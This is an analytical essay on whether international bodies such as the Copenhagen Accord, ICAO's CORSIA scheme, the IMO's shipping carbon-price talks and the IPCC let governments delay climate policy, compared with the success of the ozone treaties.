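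Governments had set the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 as their deadline for a new climate agreement. Dimitrov reports that they had abandoned the idea of a treaty by the final preparatory talks in Barcelona a month earlier. He told Andrée and Katz-Rosene that governments had accepted that Copenhagen would not impose binding obligations.

Then 119 heads of state and government arrived. They could hardly leave with nothing, and on the last day a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a short text called the Copenhagen Accord. It recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to list their own targets for 2020. Developed countries promised to work towards raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by then. Dimitrov regards the Accord as a face-saving device whose grand name could make concerned citizens think governments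 had put something in place.

Six states, among them Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, refused to accept the Copenhagen Accord. The summit worked by consensus, so it could not adopt the Accord and only took note of it. Negotiations continued under the climate convention, and in 2011 governments set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement with legal force, which they reached in Paris that year.

Dimitrov argues that the Accord's failure kept the talks going, because if all countries had accepted it, governments could have claimed that they had a climate agreement and stopped there. Many others see the Accord as the origin of the Paris system, in which each country sets its own target. The text supports this view. Countries began submitting pledges within weeks, the Cancún agreements of 2010 brought those pledges into the UN process, and the Paris Agreement also relies on national plans.

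The two readings conflict less than they appear to. The Accord supplied the pledges, and the later talks added the obligation to improve on them. Dimitrov explained that the Paris Agreement requires governments to formulate a climate plan and replace it every five years with a more ambitious one, a provision the EU fought hard for. He had a formal role in the EU delegation, so he is not a neutral judge of that achievement. Governments might have settled for pledges alone if the Accord had passed smoothly.

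There are reasons to doubt this, however. The Accord called for a review by 2015, and the same summit extended the mandates of two groups negotiating under the convention. Hardly anyone mistook the result for a success, so if the Accord was meant to hide failure, it didn't work, and a few more signatures might not have changed the headlines.

Copenhagen is also a better example than the forest case of a government holding back. The EU had already passed laws to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and it offered to go to 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. After Copenhagen it stayed at 20. We don't know whether it would have chosen 30 without any talks, and the offer may have been a bargaining tactic. But if the talks did keep the EU from choosing 30, that was because it hoped for a real agreement, and had little to do with an empty institution giving it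 cover.

### Three cases that Dimitrov chose

Dimitrov picked his cases because he thought governments had created empty institutions. The cases show that such institutions exist and give good reason to think that some governments wanted them to be empty, but not how common they are. To find out whether they reduce pressure for policy, we would want to compare them with talks that failed and left no institution behind. The forest talks don't provide that comparison, since some UN body was almost always discussing forests from 1995 onwards.

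Governments accepted the Forum and never agreed a forest treaty, while some refused the Accord and a climate treaty followed six years later. Dimitrov's theory would predict this, but the two problems differed in many other ways. The climate talks already had a founding treaty and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for developed countries, and they attracted far more public attention. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered.

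Other writers have used the term much more loosely. An essay in The Cairo Review (2023) calls the annual UN climate conferences empty institutions because they don't produce substantial binding commitments. But those conferences adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, so they had the power to make rules, whatever the merits of those rules.

Dimitrov said that the Paris Agreement is "not clearly an empty institution", because many of the governments that negotiated it seriously wanted strong policy. But he also thought that countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use it as an excuse for weak policies at home. If he is right, a government can use an agreement as cover even when others negotiated it in earnest, so proof that a body has real powers would not rule out its being used this way.

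## Aviation and shipping emissions: a problem assigned to two UN agencies in 1997

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries but excluded emissions from fuel burned on international flights and voyages. Article 2(2) instead required those countries to pursue limits on these emissions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). It set no target or deadline.

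Both agencies can make binding rules, unlike the UN Forum on Forests. They also date from the 1940s, so nobody can have designed them to keep climate policy weak. Governments had failed to agree on how to divide these emissions among themselves, and passed the problem to the agencies.

### Why the emissions belonged to no country

A ship may have a Greek owner and a Liberian flag, refuel in Singapore, and carry Brazilian soya to China. Climate negotiators considered several ways to assign its emissions, and each had a drawback. Assigning them to the country that sells the fuel would make Singapore responsible for a large share of world shipping emissions, and ships could refuel wherever the rules were loosest. If the flag country were responsible, owners could switch flags. Dividing the emissions between the countries of departure and arrival makes more sense, but a ship can add a stop just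 outside a regulated area so that only the last short leg counts. Governments chose none of these options, and countries still report the emissions separately from their national totals.

The Kyoto article also fitted badly with how the agencies work. It put the duty on industrialised countries alone, whereas ICAO and the IMO normally apply the same rule to every aircraft or ship. China, India and others argued that rich countries should go first. Shipping countries replied that if a rule covered only some flags, owners would just re-register their ships under others. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they gave governments grounds to object to almost any proposal.

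### Europe charges foreign airlines, then stops

ICAO's members considered a global system for trading emissions permits and dropped the idea in 2004, leaving states free to include aviation in their own systems. In 2007 they urged states not to charge other countries' airlines without those countries' consent, but European governments formally rejected that condition.

A year later the EU adopted a law to charge for all flights to and from the European Economic Area, as Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026) recounts. The EU's emissions trading system caps total emissions, and companies hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. From January 2012 an American airline would need allowances for an entire flight from San Francisco to London, including the part over the United States. American airlines challenged the law, and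 the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011.

Other governments then put pressure on the EU. China barred its airlines from joining the system without permission, and Airbus said that China was holding back aircraft orders because of the charge. More than 20 governments met in Moscow in February 2012 and listed possible countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law that allowed the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

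In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside the area while keeping it for flights within it. The EU described this as a way to support ICAO's work. Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, warned that the full charge would return automatically if ICAO's 2013 assembly failed to make progress. That assembly agreed to develop a global scheme by 2016, and in October 2016 the next one adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

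### What the offsetting scheme achieves

CORSIA lets airlines emit as much as they like, provided they pay for cuts elsewhere to offset emissions above a baseline, now 85 per cent of the 2019 level. If emissions on the covered routes returned to their 2019 level, airlines would have to offset 15 per cent of them. The EU system, by contrast, requires an allowance for every tonne airlines emit.

The scheme has required very little of airlines so far. In its pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, the baseline was the full 2019 level, and traffic had not recovered from the pandemic, so airlines had nothing to offset. They do not have to buy and retire credits until 2028, according to Mondaq. Participation is voluntary through 2026, and Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026) notes that some exemptions will remain after that, such as those for flights to and from the least developed countries.

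The credits are a weak point. An airline can pay for a project that protects a forest or replaces smoky stoves, but researchers have often found that such projects cut emissions by less than claimed. ICAO screens the programmes that issue credits, which should help, but calculating each project's cuts still requires guessing what would have happened without it. The scheme's most solid achievement may be that airlines in most countries now measure and report the emissions of their international flights.

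EU law required the Commission to assess by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough, and to propose a wider European charge if it had not. The Commission proposed one on 17 July. IATA, the airlines' own association, also wants the scheme strengthened, judging by the title of its *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026).

### Did Europe's threat produce the scheme?

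The timing suggests that pressure from the EU led ICAO to act. ICAO's members had discussed carbon pricing for more than a decade without adopting a scheme. They agreed to develop one less than a year after the EU suspended its charge, and they finished it in the year the extended suspension was due to expire.

The threat wasn't the only cause. In 2010, before the charge took effect, ICAO's members had set a goal of keeping net emissions from growing after 2020. Many airlines preferred one global scheme to a patchwork of national charges, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 made it awkward for aviation to have no policy. But the EU had passed its law in 2008, so fear of it may also explain the 2010 goal and the airlines' preference. The European law probably brought the scheme forward by some years. Europe did not get the scheme it wanted, because the countries that had resisted a charge also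 helped to write CORSIA.

Governments' work on a global scheme gave the EU a reason to keep its own charge suspended. It extended the suspension in 2014, 2017 and 2023, each time citing ICAO's work. In July 2026 the Association of Asia Pacific Airlines also cited CORSIA, backing ICAO's objection that a wider European charge would be inconsistent with "the only global market-based measure" for international flights, according to TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026).

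The EU had a law in force, suspended most of it, and cited an international body as the reason. This is better evidence of cover than anything in the forest case. Without ICAO, the EU might have kept the charge, which would make this a case of displacement. It might also have given in to China and the United States anyway, in which case ICAO only gave it a face-saving reason to back down.

The Commission's 2026 proposal helps to separate these explanations. From 2029 it would charge for flights that leave the area for airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. This range includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates' main hubs, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commission first planned to charge for every departing flight. Its transport, industry and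 trade departments resisted because they feared for the airlines' competitiveness and expected retaliation. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) estimates, according to Exame, that the compromise leaves out about 47 per cent of European aviation's emissions.

Fear of retaliation explains better than respect for CORSIA why the Commission's proposal would charge flights to Dubai but not to New York. Respect for CORSIA would give the Commission little reason to treat the two differently. The proposal is partly meant to stop airlines from moving connections to Turkey or the Gulf to avoid the charge, but that doesn't explain why flights to New York are exempt. ICAO's scheme probably helped the suspension last by making it easier to defend, but the EU would have had trouble keeping the full charge even without it. Even if the proposal passes unchanged, the suspension, which began as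 a one-year pause, will have lasted about 17 years for flights to the Gulf and longer for flights to New York.

### Shipping gets a draft rule

The IMO was also slow. In 2011 its members voted, over the objections of several countries, to set energy-efficiency standards for new ships. They discussed a carbon price too, but suspended those talks in 2013. It took them until 2023 to set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050.

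The plan for reaching it, the Net-Zero Framework, would amend the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes how the framework would work. Large ships, which produce 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, would have to meet two fuel standards that tighten every year. A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay a fee into a fund run by the IMO, and one that also missed the easier standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

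According to the Cato Institute's *The UN's Global Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2026), which opposes the plan, the fees would be $100 a tonne for modest shortfalls and $380 for larger ones. Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tonnes in a year when the easier standard would allow it 9,600 and the stricter one 8,300. It would pay $380 for each of the 400 tonnes above the easier standard and $100 for each of the 1,300 tonnes between the two, for a total of $282,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. This average charge starts low because the fees apply only to the shortfall, and it rises as the standards tighten.

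In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the framework. The IMO's environment committee approved it anyway by 63 votes to 16. Formal adoption was scheduled for October.

### How opponents stopped the vote

In October 2025 the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi Arabian motion to adjourn for a year. Before the vote, the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

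Adopting the framework required two thirds of the votes cast. In April its supporters had 80 per cent, not counting abstentions. In October, only 49 of the 106 countries that voted for or against adjourning (46 per cent) wanted to continue. If those 49 had supported the framework and the other 57 had opposed it, it would have fallen 22 votes short. This is a rough guide, because some of the 57 may only have wanted more time. Adjourning allowed governments that had supported the framework in April to back away without voting against it.

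In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and other oil producers said any framework needed consensus, although the IMO's rules don't require it. When the committee met again in April and May, it kept the framework as its negotiating text but agreed to consider alternatives. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) put the number of supporters at 55 to 59. By September, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), observers thought at least two thirds of states favoured some central pricing system, which would have been enough to adopt one.

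The Financial Times published an interview with Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, during the decisive meeting in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. She said she had warned the main flag states that supporting the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars", according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). World Journal's *誰敢支持碳稅就制裁 美國加強施壓航運大國*, which draws on the same interview, adds that she cited her agency's proposal to charge Spanish ships $200,000 for each call at an American port, made after Spain closed its ports to American ships carrying cargo to Israel. World Journal also reports that the US had earlier threatened to revoke the visas of relatives of diplomats from small island states.

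Flag states are a good target for such threats. An amendment to the pollution treaty fails, even after adoption, if countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage object. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest registries, and Liberia and Panama opposed the proposed fund.

Opponents also object on principle. The Cato Institute argues that a UN committee would set a tax on world trade without a vote in any legislature. The United States has no veto, and keeping its own fleet out of the scheme would hardly help, because foreign-flagged ships carry more than 99 per cent of its international trade. Zaritsky and Patrick put the cost at about $15 a year per American by 2030 and think Washington objects mainly to a tax that it would neither collect nor spend. A government can hold that objection sincerely, and if it does, it doesn't need a forum as cover for not acting.

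### What the December 2026 meeting decided

The committee neither adopted nor rejected the framework. PortNews (2026) reports that it extended its meeting into the day it had reserved for a vote. The special session at which members could have adopted the rules did not resume. In the closing plenary, members approved an outline for a new legal text. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said talks in April 2027 would focus on this text and not return to the framework, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

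The outline is weaker in several ways, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) sets out:

| | Framework of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel standards | Two, with targets from 2028 to 2035 | One that later splits into two; no numbers or date for the split |
| Ships that fall short | Buy units, which pay into a fund | Could instead invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns |
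| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030 |

A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. Carbon Brief points out that this option could leave a company better off for missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, because shipowners would choose profitable projects.

Each side described the result differently. The US State Department announced that it had prevented a global carbon tax. The European Commission said that countries had agreed on measures to cut emissions, though cash.ch (2026) noted that the Commission avoided the name "Net-Zero Framework". T&E, in *‘Groundhog day’ climate talks leave shipping industry adrift*, said the talks were back to square one. T&E's account is the most accurate on the targets, since members have to negotiate them again. The framework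 could still return in theory, because the committee may resume the special session on 15 October 2027.

Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines and checks the rules would need. His argument is serious because a rule that the largest flag states won't enforce would achieve little. But waiting for unity gives the most determined opponents something close to a veto. Tonga attached a statement to the draft warning that it was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

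The United States boasted of having stopped the forum, whereas a government using it as cover would be expected to praise its work. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe blamed "petrostates and oil companies" and said his country might go to the International Court of Justice. This fits the finding of Zangl and colleagues that governments that block a decision tend to attract the blame. The countries in between may have gained more protection, because with no vote in December they did not have to choose publicly between the United States and the EU.

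### The European rules that apply meanwhile

Shipping companies already pay for some of their emissions. The EU's carbon market has included shipping since 2024, and covers all emissions from voyages between two European ports and half of those from voyages between a European port and one elsewhere. The IMO's delay does not suspend these charges (Libnanews, *Die IMO berichtet über die Entscheidung zu einem globalen Kohlenstoffpreis*, 2026). Since 2025, a second EU law, FuelEU Maritime, has also required ships to use fuel that is less polluting, by 2 per cent at first and 80 per cent by 2050.

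The EU could have had a carbon price for ships much earlier. In 2009 its lawmakers wrote that if no international agreement covered shipping by the end of 2011, the Commission should propose European rules to take effect by 2013. No agreement was reached, but in 2012 the Commission said it still preferred a global solution through the IMO and proposed only that ships monitor their emissions. The carbon price took effect in 2024, 11 years after the date the lawmakers had set.

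This looks like displacement. Retaliation explains less here than it does for aviation, because the EU never tried to charge ships in those years. But the dispute over airlines was at its worst in 2012 and probably discouraged the Commission from starting another. European shipowners also lobbied against regional rules. The IMO was the stated reason, and probably one of several real ones.

EU law now treats failure at the IMO as a reason for the EU to consider doing more. If the IMO has not adopted a global carbon price by 2028, the Commission must examine whether the EU should charge for more than half of the emissions from voyages between the EU and other regions.

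### Did the agencies absorb the problem, or did opponents stop them?

Critics can say the two agencies had charge of the problem for decades without solving it. Twenty-nine years after Kyoto, no global rule puts a price on ships' emissions, and airlines have yet to pay for their first compulsory offsets. International aviation's emissions more than doubled between 1990 and 2019. In both industries, the EU held back its own rule and cited the agency as the reason.

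Defenders of the IMO can answer that an empty institution could not have drafted a binding rule with a price on emissions and won the support of most countries that voted in April 2025. No state could have produced the same result alone. The EU, for example, can charge a ship that calls at Rotterdam, but not one that carries iron ore from Brazil to China. On this reading, the forum worked until powerful governments threatened its members.

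The first account better fits the years up to about 2012, when neither agency came close to a carbon price, so no outside power had to block one. The second better fits the shipping talks since 2023, but its claim about acting alone is too strong, because a charge at European ports already covers part of the problem and other large importers could add their own. T&E wants a "coalition of the willing" to go ahead without the IMO.

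European rules also seem to have helped the global talks. German shipowners support an IMO rule because they already face stricter rules than their competitors. According to World Journal, DiBella said the American position had shifted somewhat after lobbying by the industry, which wants one global measure instead of a growing number of regional ones. The shift was small, since she still opposed a carbon price.

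The same lobbying could later weaken the European rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants IMO measures to replace regional carbon prices once the IMO measures are in force, and Dominguez has urged governments to align their laws with the global rules when these are final. If the IMO adopts something like the December outline, the EU will have to decide whether to replace a charge that already works with a weaker global one.

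## Ozone and climate science: when study came before rules

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed in March 1985, did not require anyone to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. Thirty months later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and have since phased out nearly all of them. This is the best evidence that a forum that starts with only study can later produce rules.

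Climate policy began in a similar way. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science, and in 1992 they signed a convention without binding limits on emissions. Global emissions are still near their record high.

### National bans came before the ozone convention

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans in the 1930s. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that these gases drift unchanged to the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which repeatedly destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974.

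Some governments acted before anyone had measured the damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans around the same time. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, agreed in 1980 to cut CFC use in sprays by 30 per cent and not to add production capacity. Its factories had spare capacity, so they could still increase output.

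Talks on a convention opened in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, which had already banned CFCs in sprays, came to support a worldwide ban. The European Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each proposal would have required little change from its supporters and burdened the other side. They could not agree, so they left limits out of the convention. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) describes the result as a framework for cooperation on research, observation and scientific assessment.

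The convention was weak but not empty in Dimitrov's sense, because its members could add binding protocols. In a separate resolution, governments asked UNEP to continue the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

There is little sign that these talks displaced national rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1980 that it was considering wider limits on CFCs, then shelved the idea. But the Reagan administration took office in January 1981, a year before the talks opened, and its dislike of regulation better explains the EPA's decision.

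### What changed in two years

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring, a loss that no computer model had predicted. According to NASA, the lowest reading there fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

The discovery of the ozone hole made a theoretical danger look real. When governments agreed to large cuts in CFCs in Montreal in September 1987, researchers were still flying aircraft through the hole to find out what caused it. Governments did not yet have proof that CFCs were responsible for the hole, which was the most alarming evidence of ozone loss.

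American law probably mattered at least as much. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to do so, and a settlement set deadlines in 1987 for a decision. Members of Congress also introduced bills to cut CFCs at home and restrict imports from countries that did not do the same.

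This changed what American companies wanted. If they were going to face limits anyway, they wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. In September 1986 the main industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, endorsed international limits. DuPont, the world's largest producer, did the same.

The prospect of regulation helped produce the CFC substitutes that made regulation affordable. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked too expensive to sell. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

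British and French producers had more to lose from cuts, and their governments resisted longest. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands pressed them from inside the European Community.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The protocol froze each industrialised country's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then required a cut of 20 per cent and later 50 per cent. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and could later restrict products that contained CFCs.

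Joint rules are hard to get because there is an advantage to staying out. These trade measures reduced that advantage. A country that refused to join would lose access to most of the world's market for CFCs, and a company would gain little by moving its factory there.

The protocol also made the cuts easy to tighten. Members review them against new scientific assessments at least every four years. If they can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can deepen the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries with the costs, which made it easier for China and India to join.

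The United States had, in effect, waited for the international negotiations. The EPA issued its domestic rule in August 1988 to carry out what governments had agreed in Montreal. On a strict definition this was deferral, since the US government had a legal deadline and put off its own decision while it negotiated. But the delay was short, and the agreement covered factories that no American rule could have reached.

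The Vienna Convention deserves some credit for this, though perhaps less than the dates suggest. It kept negotiators and scientists in regular contact, and the resolution gave them a date. But American law and industry's change of position would have pushed governments towards an agreement anyway.

### The ozone layer since then

Scientists review the state of the ozone layer every four years for the protocol's members. The 2022 assessment confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, as Braun (2023), in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, reported. It projected that, with current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before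 the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty works. WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic was missing up to 36.7 million tonnes of ozone in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, attributes this mainly to unusually strong winds that trapped cold air over the pole. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been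 as high as in 2000.

In Kigali in 2016, members also extended the protocol to address climate warming by agreeing to reduce hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals had replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. The 2022 assessment estimated that the reduction would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because governments expected this use to decline. According to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), it instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Even this forum's members postpone decisions. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 they could not agree on measures that included action against illegal trade, and left the matter for the following year.

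### When a call for research is a way to delay

Politicians can call for more research to put off a rule without denying that a problem exists. The request sounds careful, and nearly every question about the atmosphere does need more study.

Governments don't need an international forum to use research as a reason for delay. In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain, and the Reagan administration argued for much of the decade that new controls should wait for better science. Congress adopted them in 1990. Agrawala (1997) reports in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* that lawmakers complained that the programme might not give them what they needed in time.

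Waiting can be the right choice, though. Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents damage of 30 if a hazard is real, and the government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is. If the government acts now, its expected gain is 0.4 × 30 − 10, or 2. If it waits for a study that will settle the question, the delay reduces the benefit by a quarter, to 22.5, but it can then adopt the rule only if the hazard is real. Its expected gain is then 0.4 × (22.5 − 10), or 5.

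With these numbers, waiting is better until the chance that the hazard is real reaches about 57 per cent. If the rule cost 20, the threshold would rise to about 73 per cent. A government can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence before it rebuilds its energy supply than before it bans some spray cans. But if delaying the cheaper rule lost half its benefit, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

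The calculation assumes that the study will answer the question and that the government will act on the answer. Both assumptions are doubtful when officials call for research but won't say what finding would persuade them or when they expect it. The calculation also treats study and action as alternatives, but governments can often do both. The United States kept studying the ozone layer after it banned most CFC sprays.

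Agrawala's comparison of three environmental problems suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to government action on climate change. He thinks the science of climate change in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the science of ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the science of acid rain in 1979, when they signed a convention on air pollution. But climate change lacked a group of influential governments that already wanted a treaty, and acting on it threatened the energy industries at the centre of most economies.

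### Why the United States wanted a climate panel

In 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring more warming than humanity had ever experienced. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just secured the Vienna Convention and wanted a climate convention next. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action.

American agencies disagreed about how to respond. Agrawala's history distinguishes several positions:

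- The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and did not justify expensive policies.
- The Department of Energy objected to using the Villach report as grounds for a convention because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects a less noble reason as well, since the department had its own climate assessment and had tried without much success to promote it at Villach.
- The EPA and the State Department supported the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first, to settle disputed science.

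The US agencies compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The Department of Energy got the official experts it wanted, and the administration got a chance to buy time. Agrawala sums up the administration's attitude as "let's study the problem more". The EPA and the State Department got a process that would involve other countries and make a convention easier to reach later. The United States pressed the idea on WMO, whose executive council called for such a body in 1987.

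The claim that American officials wanted the panel in order to slow things down is therefore partly true. Some did, while others supported it because they hoped it would lead to a treaty. American officials also wanted to control who ran the process, and they proposed that WMO and UNEP share the panel because Tolba had alienated some US allies during the ozone talks. A literature review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, goes further and says governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

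Agrawala's evidence on motives has limits. He worked for the panel in 1994 and 1995, and for the agencies' arguments he relies heavily on an account co-written by Alan Hecht, one of the officials involved. He also says that much of the process remains a mystery. But his dates rule out two explanations for the decision to set up the panel. WMO's council acted a year before both the hot American summer of 1988 and the Toronto conference that called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

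### Did the panel buy time?

Agrawala doubts that Tolba would have got a convention sooner if nobody had proposed a panel, because so few governments were ready to support a convention in 1985. An advisory group of six experts already existed, but it had no budget and no duty to report to governments. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on it and later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

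A meeting of ministers from more than 60 countries in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in November 1989 provides better evidence of deferral. Many industrialised countries wanted to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000, but the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union would not commit to that date. The ministers instead declared that industrialised countries should stabilise emissions as soon as possible, at levels that the IPCC and a conference the following year would consider. Governments that did not want a target could now cite the IPCC, which had not yet reported, as a reason to wait.

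But the panel did not stop other governments from acting. In 1990 West Germany set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by at least a quarter by 2005, and the European Community agreed to hold its emissions at the 1990 level by 2000. The governments most eager to wait for the panel had little wish to set targets anyway, so the panel seems to have given them cover more than it displaced action they would otherwise have taken. That cover lasted less than a year, because the IPCC approved its first report in August 1990.

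The report then made waiting harder to defend. In it, the panel predicted that, without new policies, the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the previous 10,000 years. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, so those that oppose action can try to weaken them, but this prediction stayed in. Agrawala writes that by most accounts the report helped drive the negotiations that led to the 1992 convention.

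Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired those negotiations, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have reached a convention without the IPCC. He thought the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. If he is right, the intergovernmental form that some American officials wanted in order to slow action helped to speed up the treaty. One of the panel's working groups had also drafted possible elements of a convention, which saved the negotiators time.

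Ripert is probably too certain. He had chaired an IPCC committee, and other events were pushing in the same direction. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, points to extreme weather in the United States and the success of the ozone talks. The panel also had little influence on what governments agreed to do. Agrawala finds that its reports were good at raising and sustaining concern but much less useful in shaping policy, partly because its work on impacts and responses was far more uncertain than its work on the climate.

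### What the 1992 convention left open

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not say how much warming would be dangerous. The European Community had wanted binding limits, but the United States had refused them. Under the convention, developed countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was too vague to clearly require it.

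The convention also left open who should make later cuts and who should pay. Its members never agreed on a voting rule, so they have had to take most decisions by consensus, as at Copenhagen in 2009.

The IPCC's second report, in 1995, found that humans were having a "discernible" influence on the climate. The chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, argued that governments should move past the scientific debate and accept binding limits. In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. But the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining any agreement that set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

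### Two weak texts, two outcomes

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| Limits in its text | None | An aim of returning to 1990 levels, for developed countries |
| First protocol with binding limits | 1987 | 1997 |
| Protocol in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Result | Nearly 99% of banned substances phased out | Emissions in 2025 roughly half as high again as in 1990 |

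Global greenhouse gas emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to a UN report covered in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Current policies could lead to warming of 2.8°C by 2100. Emissions might have been higher without the climate talks, but the talks have been far less successful than the Montreal Protocol.

The climate convention looked more promising on paper than the Vienna Convention because it alone had a numerical aim. Both allowed members to add protocols, and in both cases governments later set a deadline for adopting one and met it.

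The differences were mostly outside the texts. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba during the ozone talks, told Agrawala that "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics". Only a few companies made CFCs. For most of them CFCs were a minor part of the business, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements. Coal and oil companies had no similar prospect. The United States, the biggest producer of CFCs, wanted a strong protocol by 1987 and could credibly threaten to act without one. On climate, it was the biggest emitter and the main opponent of binding limits.

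Supporters of the framework-then-protocol path argue that it brings reluctant governments into a process while they are still unsure about the problem, and lets them add rules when they know more. The ozone and climate treaties both fit that description. But people remember the ozone treaty because it worked, so it doesn't show how often a weak start leads to strong rules.

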